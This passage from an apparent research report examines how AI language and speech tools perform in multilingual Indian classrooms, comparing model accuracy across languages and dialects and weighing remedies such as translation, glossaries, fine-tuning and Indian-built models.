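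Berman and colleagues also report that answers contained more of the expected words in languages with more speakers. The number of speakers is probably a proxy for the amount of training text. Farsi has about a third as many speakers as Hindi by the paper's figures, but answers in Farsi were better on every measure, and Common Crawl has more than three times as many pages in Farsi as in Hindi.

### Why code is different

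The language of a request makes much less difference when the model writes code. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) 230 tasks in Python and 230 in Java. Native speakers corrected the translations of the tasks into Hindi, Chinese, Spanish and Italian, so there is much less doubt about translation quality than in the teaching tasks. The researchers ran each task ten times and tested whether the programs worked.

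In Python, each model's success rate with Hindi requests was within about one percentage point of its rate with English ones. Chinese requests succeeded more often than English ones for all three models, by 3 to 7 percentage points. In Java, switching from English to Hindi barely changed the success rates of GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, but Claude's fell from 37.1% to 17.9%. Only 33.9% of the Java programs Claude wrote from Hindi requests compiled into a runnable program, compared with 49.0% from English requests.

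A model given a programming task in Hindi has to understand Hindi, but it writes the program in Python, and the function names in these tasks stayed in English. A science explanation is harder because the model has to write every sentence in Hindi. The comments in the generated programs, which are notes for human readers, often mixed English with the language of the request. So a computer science teacher in a Hindi-medium school might get a working program with notes that some pupils can't read.

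Faulty code is also easier to catch than a wrong explanation of, say, the monsoon, because a program that doesn't compile produces an error message and tests can catch many wrong results. Most of the programs in the study failed their tests whatever the language, but a class that ran the tests would see the failures.

### Which errors grow outside English?

The growth in visible errors is much better documented. Curators corrected the language of nearly every Kannada section in the Karnataka lesson plans, and a subject teacher fluent in Kannada would probably have noticed many of the faults.

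Hidden errors increase too, but less evenly. In Hindi, they rose sharply for the small Llama model and hardly at all for the large one, apart from the missing words. Marking got worse in Hindi and Telugu. Nobody seems to have counted false statements in languages such as Santali and Bodo, where the shortage of text should make them more common.

The number of language mistakes is also a poor guide to the number of factual ones. *Acharya 2.0* (Parida, Dhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hindi tutor that looks up passages in school textbooks before it answers. Three native speakers rated 50 of its answers. A version built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model often dropped letters from the beginning or end of words, which any reader would notice. But the researchers also found fully readable answers that were factually wrong, though they don't report how many.

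A model can answer a question correctly in English but get it wrong in another language. MBZUAI's *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models* describes how researchers at the Abu Dhabi university searched for such questions and collected 6,600 question pairs covering 16 languages. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got nearly 100% in English, but their accuracy fell by more than 50% on average in the other languages. Because the researchers were searching for failures, these results don't measure the error rate on ordinary questions. Still, a teacher who checks a tool only in English can miss errors it makes in the classroom language.

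There is no good evidence on whether wrong answer keys are more common outside English. In Karnataka, the curators found faulty answer options in the English drafts, before any translation. Even a low error rate matters for a quiz. In the Nepal study, 1.9% of GPT-4o's solutions were wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, the answer key for a ten-question quiz would have about a 17% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, and the teacher would have to solve all ten problems to be sure of finding it.

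### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the four teaching tasks, the Nepal test or the 54 questions with the leading models of late 2026. Tests of slightly older models suggest that the gap has narrowed in widely used languages but still exists. On Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, which is based mainly on general knowledge questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95 in English and averaged 92 across languages.

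Longer conversations may be harder. LILT, a company that sells multilingual data services, translated a set of conversation tests into Arabic, German and Korean. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 51–54% in English and lower in the other languages, though LILT says translation faults were one cause. *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?* found that Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from 2025, consistently did better at mathematics in English than in German, French or Luxembourgish.

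Oxford University Press has tested models from 2026 on more than 1,000 teaching tasks, including lesson planning and feedback. These tasks are much closer to classroom work than a general knowledge exam is, but they concern language teaching, and the test doesn't compare the same lesson across pupils' home languages.

A school also cannot assume that a newer version of a model will be better in its language. TechRadar's *'A transformative moment'* reports a multilingual comparison in which the latest version of GPT did worse than smaller models on several writing tasks, although the previous version had been competitive with them.

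## How do the tools cope when a class mixes languages or speaks instead of typing?

Models usually handle a question that mixes Hindi and English at least as well as one in plain Hindi, but many do worse when people type Indian languages in Roman letters. Speech is harder. In 2026 tests, the best speech recognisers got about one word in 20 wrong in Hindi phone conversations, one in five in Bhojpuri and one in four in Maithili. In a separate test of Santali, the best recogniser got more than half the words wrong. These figures are for adult speech, and there is little recent evidence on Indian children.

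### Three languages in one lesson

*Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (Shashidhara, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found that teachers in four low-fee private schools in Delhi taught mainly in Hindi. English was the official medium of instruction, but this mostly meant that the textbooks were in English. A science teacher there might explain in Hindi why leaves are green, write "chlorophyll" on the board because the exam will use that word, and accept an answer in Bhojpuri from a child whose family comes from Bihar. Accepting that answer lets the teacher check whether the child understood the idea without also testing the child's Hindi or English.

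Many tools are designed for one standard language at a time, so they fit lessons that mix languages poorly. A teacher who sets the tool to Hindi may get a Hindi word for chlorophyll that appears nowhere in the class's textbook. Speech recognisers have a similar problem. *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser for 65 Indian languages and dialects that writes a mixed sentence entirely in the script of the language it identifies as the main one. If it misidentifies that language, the whole transcript can be in the wrong script.

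Mixed language can be a teaching choice or a fault, depending on the class. Curators of the Kannada lesson plans corrected stray English phrases such as "Oxygen *cakra*", which was a fault because those pupils use Kannada textbooks. In a class with English textbooks, it would be sensible to keep "oxygen cycle" in English within a Kannada explanation. A teacher can ask whether pupils need the English word for their book or exam, and whether the tool uses it consistently. Even deliberate mixing has a drawback when the subject is English. Teachers in Delhi said that pupils often needed Hindi to follow the lesson, but that using it held back their fluency.

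### Mixed sentences

A pupil might type "Plants *ko* sunlight *kyun chahiye*?", which means "Why do plants need sunlight?" The question uses English nouns in a Hindi sentence, where *ko* marks the plants as what needs something, *kyun* means "why" and *chahiye* means "is needed".

Mixing English words into a question may help the model. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) used the IndicKLAR test set to ask nine open models the same factual questions in English, in Indian languages and in mixtures of the two. Accuracy in an Indian language was up to about 50 percentage points lower than in English, but accuracy on mixed questions came within about five points of the English score. English words probably make it easier for a model to find facts it learned from English text.

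*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) found no such benefit when it tested how often three older open models answered without inventing content. Llama 3.1 did so 86.4% of the time in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in Hinglish. Qwen2.5 scored 81.5%, 3.3% and 5.9%. The low scores may partly reflect harsh marking of Hindi answers. Still, in both tests mixing languages was no worse than using the Indian language alone, so a school has more reason to worry about the model's Hindi than about the mixing.

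The model may also reply in the wrong language. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested 19 models on instructions that mixed English with Indian languages, all in Roman letters. Nearly all the models did worse on these than on English instructions, and some replies switched mostly to English. A correct answer in English is little help to a pupil who needed part of the explanation in Hindi.

### Indian languages in Roman letters

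A Kannada speaker with an English keyboard might type *gunakara andre enu?* ("What is multiplication?"), and another might spell the first word *gunaakaara*. Kannada has no fixed spelling in English letters, and most people leave out distinctions that Kannada script makes, such as the one between its two common "n" sounds.

Writing Hindi in Roman letters is common, at least on social media. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of mixed Hindi–English content in which 93% of posts by native Hindi speakers were in Roman letters and under 3% in Devanagari. The share among teachers and pupils could be much lower, because phone keyboards have improved since then and schoolwork is more formal.

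The best recent measurements come from health messages. In *Script Gap* (2025), models' accuracy often fell by more than 15 points in Nepali when messages were in Roman letters instead of native script, and some models lost 20–30 points in Kannada and Telugu. People who type in Roman letters may also write different kinds of message, so a second test compared identical messages in both scripts. The change of script alone lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and by about 3 points for a good model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

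Converting romanised text back to its own script is not a simple fix. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) put text in Bengali dialects into Roman letters, then converted it back using fixed rules. Only 2–14% of the texts came back unchanged, and the models recovered almost none of the accuracy they had lost on the romanised text. A converter that uses context to choose between possible words might do better.

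### How errors build up in a voice tool

A typical voice tool uses a speech recogniser to turn the recording into text, a language model to write a reply, and a speech synthesiser to read the reply aloud. Some tools also translate the question into English for the model and translate the answer back. The model normally gets only the transcript, so it can't check an odd word against the recording.

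The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of words it replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. Because added words count, the rate can exceed 100%.

*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognition followed by a language model on 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu. When the question was *tāmara vēṭi valla kalugutundi?* ("What causes ringworm?"), the recogniser wrote *sāmar vēṭa valla kalugutundi?*, roughly "Is Samar caused by hunting?" Two of the four words are wrong, a word error rate of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "fungus" from the correct text and "heat" from the faulty transcript.

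This recogniser's word error rate was 30.25% over the whole set, and the questions averaged 7.2 words. If errors were independent, only about 7% of questions (0.6975 to the power of 7.2) would be transcribed without an error. Yet Gemini's answers got worse on only 11.9% of the questions. Many of the errors must have been harmless, such as a different spelling or word ending, and others affected questions that Gemini got wrong anyway.

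The table shows the average quality of Gemini's answers, which Gemini itself rated from 1 to 5. Its ratings had agreed fairly well with those of Telugu speakers in a smaller check.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 |
| Recogniser's Telugu text | 3.40 |
| The recording itself | 3.28 |
| Correct text, machine-translated into English | 2.74 |
| Recogniser's text, machine-translated into English | 2.51 |

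With strong models, translation harmed results much more than speech recognition did, so a tool that uses one should probably leave the question in Telugu. Translation helped weak models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.41 with correct Telugu text and 2.08 when that text was translated into English, which matters to a school that runs a small model on its own laptop.

A model can still mishear a recording when it receives the audio directly, without a separate transcription step. When asked aloud for the state fruit of Telangana, Gemini named Bathukamma, a festival, apparently because it confused *paṇḍu* (fruit) with *paṇḍuga* (festival).

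### Dialects and tribal languages

A Bhojpuri-speaking child might say *hamrā nā bujhāil* ("I didn't understand"). In standard Hindi this is *mujhe samajh nahī̃ āyā*, which is different enough that a speech recogniser trained only on standard Hindi would probably transcribe the child's sentence poorly.

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 speech recognisers on unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages. The Indian system Sarvam Audio was the most accurate in most of them. Its error rate was 5.0% in Hindi, 14.0% in Odia and 16.3% in Kannada, but 20.9% in Bhojpuri and 24.8% in Maithili. The choice of tool can matter even more than the language, since OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 84.2% in Kannada. Error rates can also be high for people who speak a language outside its home region. They were 55–65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu,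 which is discouraging for the children of migrant workers.

The SraVaani tests cover smaller languages. The table gives word error rates for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Sarvam's Saaras v3 and SraVaani. Gemini 3 Flash and Saaras v3 do not officially support Bhojpuri, Halbi or Garo.

| Language | Gemini 3 Flash | Saaras v3 | SraVaani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Nepali | 41.4 | 38.0 | 21.5 |
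| Kannada | 32.9 | 31.2 | 27.4 |
| Maithili | 50.0 | 44.0 | 27.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 45.0 | 49.2 | 34.8 |
| Halbi (Chhattisgarh) | 63.7 | 71.5 | 51.6 |
| Santali | 72.0 | 71.0 | 57.3 |
| Garo (Meghalaya) | 69.4 | 106.2 | 9.5 |

Results for Garo, which some schools use as a medium of instruction, went from unusable to better than those for Hindi. That improvement needs caution because, as Pulikodan and colleagues acknowledge, SraVaani's training and test recordings came from the same collections, which favours their system. The Santali test contains only about seven minutes of speech. None of these comparisons includes the speech models that Bodhan AI released for schools in September 2026.

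These rates are also higher than those in *Voice of India* partly because the scoring is stricter. Many Indian words have several accepted spellings, and a test with a single reference transcript counts all but one as errors, while *Voice of India* accepts valid alternatives. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026), experienced transcribers corrected a recogniser's output but left valid spellings alone. Their versions still differed from the original human transcripts by an average of 20.4%.

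A single error rate for a language can hide large regional differences. *Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found error rates of 54.9% in Koppal and 52.2% in Gadag, both in northern Karnataka, against 18.2% in Hassan in the south. The paper suggests that contact with Urdu and Marathi has shaped northern Kannada. The exact figures are unreliable because the dataset averages only about six minutes of Kannada per district. However, *Voice of India* also found high error rates in interior Karnataka.

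Speech recognisers also make more errors on the English terms in a Hindi lesson. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten systems tested had higher error rates on English words than on the Hindi words around them. Google's Chirp 3 got 10.2% of the Hindi words wrong and 12.8% of the English words, while Shrutam, an open Hindi model, got 12.8% and 28.3% wrong. These errors matter in a science class, where the English words are often the ones pupils have to learn.

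### What Project Vaani has recorded

Project Vaani, run by the Indian Institute of Science and its technology park ARTPARK with support from Google, is collecting the speech data that recognisers lack. Its staff choose speakers by district instead of by language. They show each person pictures and ask for a description in the language the person speaks at home, so people who can't read can take part. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 31,255 hours of speech from 158,441 people in 165 districts, covering 105 languages. Local transcribers have written out 2,043 of those hours.

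Almost half of the recordings, 14,868 hours, are in Hindi. Kannada has 2,245 hours, Santali has seven hours and Dogri has 21 minutes, while Bodo is not among the 105 languages. The Hindi recordings are still useful for dialects because they come from 153 districts. Each Hindi model trained on data from a single state did better in nearby states than in distant ones.

NITI Aayog's *This IIT Madras Initiative Is Breaking Language Barriers in AI Education* (2026) gives the project's target as more than 150,000 hours from nearly a million people in all 773 districts.

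The main limitation for schools is that speakers had to be between 20 and 70, so the collection contains no pupils. The rules also required quiet surroundings, without crying children or groups of people nearby, and few classrooms meet those conditions.

### Children's voices

Children have higher voices than adults, pronounce words less consistently and hesitate more. *Automated evaluation of children's speech fluency for low-resource languages* (2025), a study of Tamil and Malay, recorded 654 sessions in classrooms because speech recognisers trained on adults did poorly with children.

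Recent word error rates for Indian schoolchildren's speech are hard to find. Gopal (2021), of the Pratham Education Foundation, found that Google's speech recogniser was 49.7% accurate on children's Hindi words. Google has improved its systems since then, so the figure is a poor guide to current tools.

Tests on adult speech suggest how speech recognition might fail in a classroom. In *Vimarsha*, even the best system got 67.4% of words wrong when people spoke very slowly, as a child does when sounding out a word. On clips with children shouting, Sarvam Audio's error rate was 177%, while the other systems stayed below 50%. Pupils often answer a teacher in one or two words, and short clips can also be harder to recognise. In *Voice of India*, Amazon's recogniser got 18.7% of words wrong in clips under two seconds, compared with 10.5% in clips longer than five seconds.

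Speech recognition is easier in a reading test because the app already has the text of the passage. Wadhwani AI has tuned a speech recogniser to pupils' voices, and government schools in Gujarat and Rajasthan use it to test reading in Grades 2 to 8. MIT Solve's *AI-Powered Oral Reading Fluency (ORF)* gives the developer's figure of 95% precision in recognising correctly read words, meaning that when the app marks a word as correct, it is right 95% of the time. The figure doesn't measure how often the app marks a correctly read word as wrong, or how well the recogniser would handle a child's own question.

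### Six days of English practice in Delhi

Shashidhara and colleagues tried a voice chatbot called ChatFriend with 23 pupils in Grades 7 and 8 at the four Delhi schools. They also interviewed six English teachers and five principals, one of them from a fifth school. The pupils mostly spoke Hindi and used the chatbot for 10–20 minutes a day over six days. OpenAI's Whisper turned their speech into text, GPT-4o mini wrote the replies, and Google's synthesiser read them aloud. Pupils could ask for help in Hindi, but the chatbot always replied in English.

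Many pupils grew more confident. Of the 17 who took part on at least five days, five spoke mainly English on the first day and 13 did on the fifth. Pupils said the chatbot didn't make them feel bad about mistakes, and all six teachers valued it as practice for shy children. The researchers had no comparison group and did not test the pupils' English before and after, so they could not show that anyone's English improved.

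Nearly all the pupils ran into recognition errors, most often with names and Hindi words. The system also had trouble with common Indian pronunciations of English, such as "school" with an extra vowel at the start. It sometimes misread or blocked sentences that were in Hindi or mixed Hindi with English, although its designers had intended pupils to use Hindi when they were stuck. Delays or system errors affected nearly half the sessions. Ten or eleven of the 23 pupils started well and then became frustrated or had a setback, often after technical trouble. One wanted to end a conversation quickly because the chatbot kept misunderstanding.

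The replies were also too difficult. The designers had told the model to write for elementary or middle school, but its English averaged a US Grade 12 reading level. The pupils' English was at about Grade 2. Teachers found the voice too fast and its accent unfamiliar. Pupils asked for slower speech, a Hindi accent and the option of a Hindi translation.

Pupils, principals and teachers wanted different things from the chatbot. Pupils liked open conversation, and 65% preferred to use it at home, where classmates couldn't hear them. All five principals wanted records of each child's progress, and most wanted pupils to start in class under supervision. Teachers were split, partly because some feared homework with the chatbot would make children dependent on phones. But principals saw phones as the only practical way to offer it widely, since only three of the five schools had working computers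 and only one let pupils go online in class.

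## Which remedies improve generated teaching content?

The evidence so far is clearest for human correction. In Karnataka, it turned badly translated Kannada lesson plans into ones that most teachers rated highly. Technical remedies have had smaller or less certain effects. Fine-tuning two general models raised their Hindi test scores by about three percentage points, and small models trained on machine-written text did about as well as those trained on web text. Indian speech recognisers now make far fewer errors than general models, although general models have mostly done better on tests of knowledge. Nobody seems to have compared these remedies on the same lessons, or shown that any of them helps pupils learn more.

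### Writing directly or translating from English

A tool can write a lesson directly in Kannada, or write it in English and then translate it. Translation lets the model work in its strongest language, and a reviewer can check the facts in English before anyone reviews the Kannada. But translation can also introduce errors, and some lessons don't work once translated. For example, an exercise that rhymes "cat" with "hat" fails in Hindi because the words for them, *billī* and *ṭopī*, don't rhyme.

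*BhashaKritika*, a paper by researchers at the Indian AI company Krutrim, compared the two methods in ten Indian languages. Without knowing which model had produced each text, annotators scored it from 1 to 5 on grammar and readability, faithfulness to the instructions, overall quality, accuracy and length. The table gives averages over the ten languages.

| Model | Direct, all criteria | Via English, all criteria | Direct, grammar | Via English, grammar |
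|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-2 | 3.43 | 3.26 | 3.18 | 2.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3 | 3.24 | 2.98 | 3.13 | 2.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.19 | 3.52 | 3.12 | 3.26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.15 | 3.27 | 3.08 | 2.93 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.13 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 2.36 |

Three of the six models scored higher overall when they wrote directly in the target language. The other three, all Llama models, scored higher when their text was written in English and then translated, though one did so by only 0.01. For five of the six models, the directly written texts had better grammar. The translated texts gained some of their marks for being a more suitable length, which matters less to a teacher who can ask for a longer lesson.

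Kannada was an exception, since five of the six models did better via English. But the Kannada was poor either way, and no model scored above 2.8 for grammar. Most of the scores for individual languages are whole tenths, which suggests that the annotators read only about ten texts per model and method, so a difference of a few tenths in one language could easily be chance.

The quality of the translator matters too. In a separate comparison, the same researchers scored Sarvam-Translate at 3.76 out of 5 and the older IndicTrans2 at 3.40. The Karnataka trial used a small translator from 2024, so its high correction rate isn't a good reason to reject translation today. Direct writing still looks like the better starting point where a model writes the language reasonably well, mainly because its grammar is better.

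### Textbook passages, including English ones

Retrieval should help most with facts and with following the syllabus. GurukulAI and the Hindi tutor Acharya 2.0 both look up textbook passages, but tests of these systems provide only weak evidence that retrieval helps in these ways.

Retrieval can fail before the model writes anything. Many search programs turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same with the teacher's request, and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. If the program handles Santali badly, a request about evaporation might return a passage about cooking.

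A pilot in *BhashaKritika* gives a rough idea of how much an unsuitable passage can harm generated text. Models wrote texts based on a document and a description of a person, such as a software engineer in Bangalore who goes to the gym at night. Automatic checks rejected 3.5% of the texts when the document suited the person and 14.4% when the researchers picked it at random. A classroom tool could avoid most search errors by letting the teacher choose the chapter from a list.

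For many languages, the only suitable textbook is in English or the state's main language. The model then has to read, for example, an English passage and write the lesson in Punjabi. *BhashaKritika* tested this step with documents that exist in both English and an Indian language. In all eight languages, automatic checks rejected slightly more texts based on the English version than on the Indian-language version. The rates were 1.0% against 0.6% in Hindi, 17.5% against 15.9% in Gujarati, and 8.0% against 5.0% in Punjabi.

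So an English textbook seems usable as a source, at least for the larger languages. However, the checks looked for the wrong language, repetition, odd length and unnatural wording, and did not test whether the content was correct. The tests also left out Santali and Bodo. An English passage also doesn't show which Punjabi term the exam will use.

### Glossaries

A glossary can supply the missing term. A program finds the technical words in the English passage, looks up their approved translations and adds them to the model's instructions, for example "multiplication: *guṇākāra*". After the model writes the lesson, the program can flag any approved term that doesn't appear.

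The glossary has to record the school subject as well as the word, because the Hindi for "power" is *shakti* in physics but *ghāt* in a lesson on exponents. Simple find-and-replace would also damage Kannada text, because Kannada adds endings to nouns and the right term may appear in a form that the glossary doesn't list. A glossary doesn't fix ungrammatical sentences either.

No published test seems to measure how much this kind of look-up improves school lessons. The translation model in the Karnataka trial was trained on sentences built around glossary terms, and it still mistranslated "multiplication". That is a reason to supply the terms when the model generates text instead of relying on its training.

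Some translation models may not be able to use a glossary this way. Bodhan AI's *Indic Translate*, released in September 2026, works best with one fixed form of request and gives unreliable results when given instructions with several steps. A developer who uses it would probably have to check its terminology afterwards.

### Fine-tuning with English and Hindi

In *Improving Multilingual Capabilities with Cultural and Local Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kadiyala, Pullakhandam and colleagues (2025) tested whether a modest amount of extra training could improve a model's Hindi without harming its English. They carried out over 140 training runs on seven open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, varying the share of Hindi in the training examples. Like the developers in Karnataka, they used LoRA, which needs much less computing power than retraining the whole model.

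The full training set had about 485,000 examples. Roughly a fifth were about Indian subjects such as law, tax, food and travel, and the rest covered general tasks such as mathematics, reasoning and summarising. The researchers used this set to train final versions of two models. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on five tests of science, general knowledge and reading.

| Model | English before | English after | Hindi before | Hindi after |
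|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.6 | 87.9 | 71.3 | 74.3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 87.4 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 78.4 |

The paper reports Qwen's new Hindi average as 74.82, but the five underlying scores average 74.28, so the gain is 3.0 points, not 3.5.

The best share of Hindi in the training data differed between the models. In trial runs with a smaller training set, Qwen's Hindi average rose from 73.0% with 10% Hindi examples to 75.6% with all Hindi examples, and its English score hardly changed. Phi-4 did best with an even split, although Kadiyala and colleagues write that it did better with less than half Hindi. It scored 79.2% with the even split, but only 75.5% with 30% Hindi and 75.6% with 60%. Such a sharp peak suggests that something besides the language mix may have differed between the runs.

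The trial runs used only 8% of the training data, yet the best of them scored higher in Hindi than the final models. Extra data of this kind evidently stopped helping early on, at least on these tests. This is encouraging for languages with few good examples, but only if the model already performs fairly well in the language, as these models did in Hindi.

Fine-tuning also lowered Phi-4's scores on a harder English test, from 42.8% to 39.1% in physics and from 47.1% to 44.2% in engineering. Qwen's scores rose in both subjects. A developer who fine-tunes a model for Hindi lessons therefore needs to retest its subject knowledge too.

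Some of the Hindi gain may come from practice with the test format. Qwen's largest improvement, 5.2 points, was on yes-or-no questions, and the researchers had deliberately included extra examples of these. None of the tests in the table required a model to write an explanation.

Qwen did almost as well when the Hindi training text was entirely machine-translated, averaging 73.9%. The researchers say this suggests the method could work in languages with little original text. But they translated the original Hindi data into English and back, so the training text kept its Indian content. Multiple-choice tests would also miss most of the awkward wording that a teacher would notice.

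### Training on machine-written text

Developers can also have existing models write new pretraining text. *BhashaKritika* describes a corpus of about 540 billion tokens in ten languages, more than twice the size of Sangraha. In most cases, the researchers asked a model to turn a web document into a textbook section, story, blog post or how-to guide. For mathematics, they supplied problems with checked solutions and asked for an explanation of the concept followed by the worked answer. This is a sensible way to produce teaching text because the model doesn't have to find the answer itself.

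About 70% of the tokens come from texts based on English documents, and another 10% are translations of an English collection written by a model. The English documents averaged 150 words and the texts based on them 414, so much of the content must have come from the model itself. The corpus may contain a lot of fluent Hindi, but it adds much less to what Hindi speakers have written about their own schools and towns.

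The researchers tested the corpus by continuing to train two copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, one on Indian-language text from the web and the other on the same amount of machine-written text. On six Indian-language tests, the machine-text copy scored 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than the web copy on two, 3.0 and 4.6 points lower on two others, and almost level on the remaining two. The web copy was slightly ahead on average.

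In a second experiment, meant to imitate a low-resource language, the researchers trained a model from scratch on 15 billion tokens of Indian web text. They then gave it either three more passes through that text or new machine-written text. The two models scored within a point of each other on every test, but both did about as well as guessing, so the experiment can't show which text was better for learning. Fifteen billion tokens is also far more than Santali or Bodo has.

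Machine-written text can spread translation errors. If a translation model uses the everyday Kannada word for a mirror instead of the textbook term in 100,000 physics lessons, the next model's training data will contain the wrong term far more often than the right one. That model may then repeat the error in text used to train its successor.

The filters in *BhashaKritika* would probably not catch this. One rejects text with unusual word sequences, but its training data includes machine-written text and Sangraha, where most of the Kannada is machine-translated. A common translation error could therefore pass. Another filter rates quality, but it was trained on a Google model's ratings, and no filter compares a translation with its original.

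The risk seems greatest in the languages that most need text. The quality filter flagged 0.6% of the Hindi texts, but 25% of the Telugu texts and 45% of the Malayalam texts. The method also requires a model that already writes the language reliably, so for now it cannot be used in languages that have no such model.

Machine-written lessons can also repeat social prejudice. In the Hindi textbook-style text, words connected with Islam tended to be used more like negative words than words connected with Hinduism were. This association was weaker than in the web documents the models had worked from, but still strong by the researchers' measure.

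### Bodhan AI's models and assistants

Bodhan AI, a non-profit based at the engineering institute IIT Madras, released four models on 4 September 2026 with AI4Bharat, a research lab at the same institute. The announced coverage is 27 languages for speech recognition, 23 each for speech output and text recognition, and 22 for translation (Vishnukumar V, 2026, *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI, AI4Bharat launches four open models for Indian languages*). Developers can download the models or use them online.

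Bodhan AI also announced two assistants that use these models. According to The Week, one is a tutor for Classes 6 to 12 that takes typed or spoken questions in 22 Indian languages and bases its answers on national and state textbooks. It is supposed to guide pupils through problems step by step and provide a digital canvas for diagrams and working. The other, for teachers, is meant to write lesson plans, worksheets and quizzes and mark uploaded work, while letting teachers edit or reject everything it produces.

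The launch reports announce these features but give no results for either assistant, so there is no public evidence yet on whether the tutor's Santali explanations are correct or the marking is fair. States publish textbooks in far fewer than 22 languages, so the tutor will often have to explain in one language textbook material written in another. The tutor also starts at Class 6, after the years in which national policy most firmly favours the home language.

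In results published by Bodhan AI, the translation model beat Sarvam Translate, a rival open model, on 500 documents. Two LLM judges passed a translation if it kept the meaning and formatting and scored at least 75 out of 100. One judge passed 62.7% of the new model's translations and 29.9% of Sarvam's. The stricter judge passed 38.2% and 16.1%, so it still failed most of the new model's translations.

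When translating single sentences from English, the new model scored slightly below Sarvam Translate in 21 of 22 Indian languages on overlap with a reference translation. Human evaluators have so far assessed only the previous release, and they slightly preferred Sarvam's sentences. In Kannada, they judged both translations good 38% of the time and both poor 17%.

An example that Bodhan AI published to show the model's Kannada misspells the name of the *Hitopadesha*, a well-known book of fables, using the wrong "t". Many Kannada teachers would notice the mistake. The model also switches between Kannada and European digits, which could confuse children in a mathematics worksheet.

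### Indian models or general ones?

Supporters of models built for Indian languages want control over the technology. A state that runs a model on its own computers can keep pupils' data there, and no foreign company can raise the price or withdraw the model. Supporters also cite cost, since a lesson plan in Kannada is far cheaper to generate with Sarvam 105B than with GPT-6 Astra. Their third argument is local knowledge. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, quoted by Vishnukumar V, says India needs to go "beyond adapting existing models to Indian languages".

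The case for general models is that they improve quickly, including in Indian languages. A large model can also draw on what it learned from English text, while a small Indian model may write smoother Hindi but cover less science. Developers of general models also spend far more on training than any Indian lab can. On this view, an Indian model may be out of date by the time a state introduces it in schools.

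The table shows results where researchers tested both kinds. The speech figures are word error rates, so lower is better. The other figures are percentages of correct words or answers.

| Task | Indian model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, average of 15 languages | Indic-Transcribe-core: 8.7 | Gemini 3 Pro: 21.1 |
| Speech, Kannada | Indic-Transcribe-core: 7.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 20.1 |
| Printed Kannada | IndicOCR: 88.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89.8 |
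| Printed Santali | IndicOCR: 74.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.2 |
| Handwritten Kannada | IndicOCR: 69.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 73.8 |
| Five tests in Hindi | Krutrim-2 12B: 63.4 | Phi-4 14B: 75.5 |

Indian models have a large lead in speech recognition. The figures come from Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core*, which uses the *Voice of India* recordings of phone conversations. According to Josh Talks (2026), the media company behind the benchmark, AI4Bharat helped make both the recogniser and the benchmark. That could favour the recogniser a little, but it probably doesn't explain a 12-point gap. Sarvam's recogniser also beat Gemini easily, with an error rate of 10.7%.

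Training data is a more likely explanation for the lead. Analytics Vidhya's *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech* reports that the system trained on 1.3 million hours of audio. Its classroom use is still limited because it handles only one speaker at a time and often mistakes Bhojpuri or Maithili for Hindi when it has to identify the language itself. The test covered 15 languages, but not Santali or Bodo, and the speakers were not schoolchildren in class.

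Text recognition is closer to being reliable. In *IndicOCR*, Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat (2026) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro read print more accurately than their own model in 18 of 23 languages, and handwriting in 12 of 13. But Gemini could hardly read any Santali or Manipuri. The cause is probably the script, since both languages have their own, and Gemini got 91.0% of words right in Bodo, which uses the same script as Hindi. The Indian model is small enough for a school to run itself, but its accuracy in Kannada would leave about 24 wrong words on a 200-word page, so someone would still have to proofread a scanned textbook before using it in a lesson tool.

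General models do better than Indian models on knowledge. Kadiyala and colleagues found that Phi-4, before any fine-tuning, scored 12 points higher in Hindi than Krutrim-2, an Indian model of similar size. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but in 2026 Gemma 4 31B also beat Sarvam 30B on questions about India. Some scores for Indian models may be unfairly low. Kadiyala and colleagues recorded 24.2% for Sarvam 1 on a Hindi version of MMLU, which is no better than guessing, while Sarvam reports 44.5% on a Kannada version. Different testing methods probably explain much of that gap.

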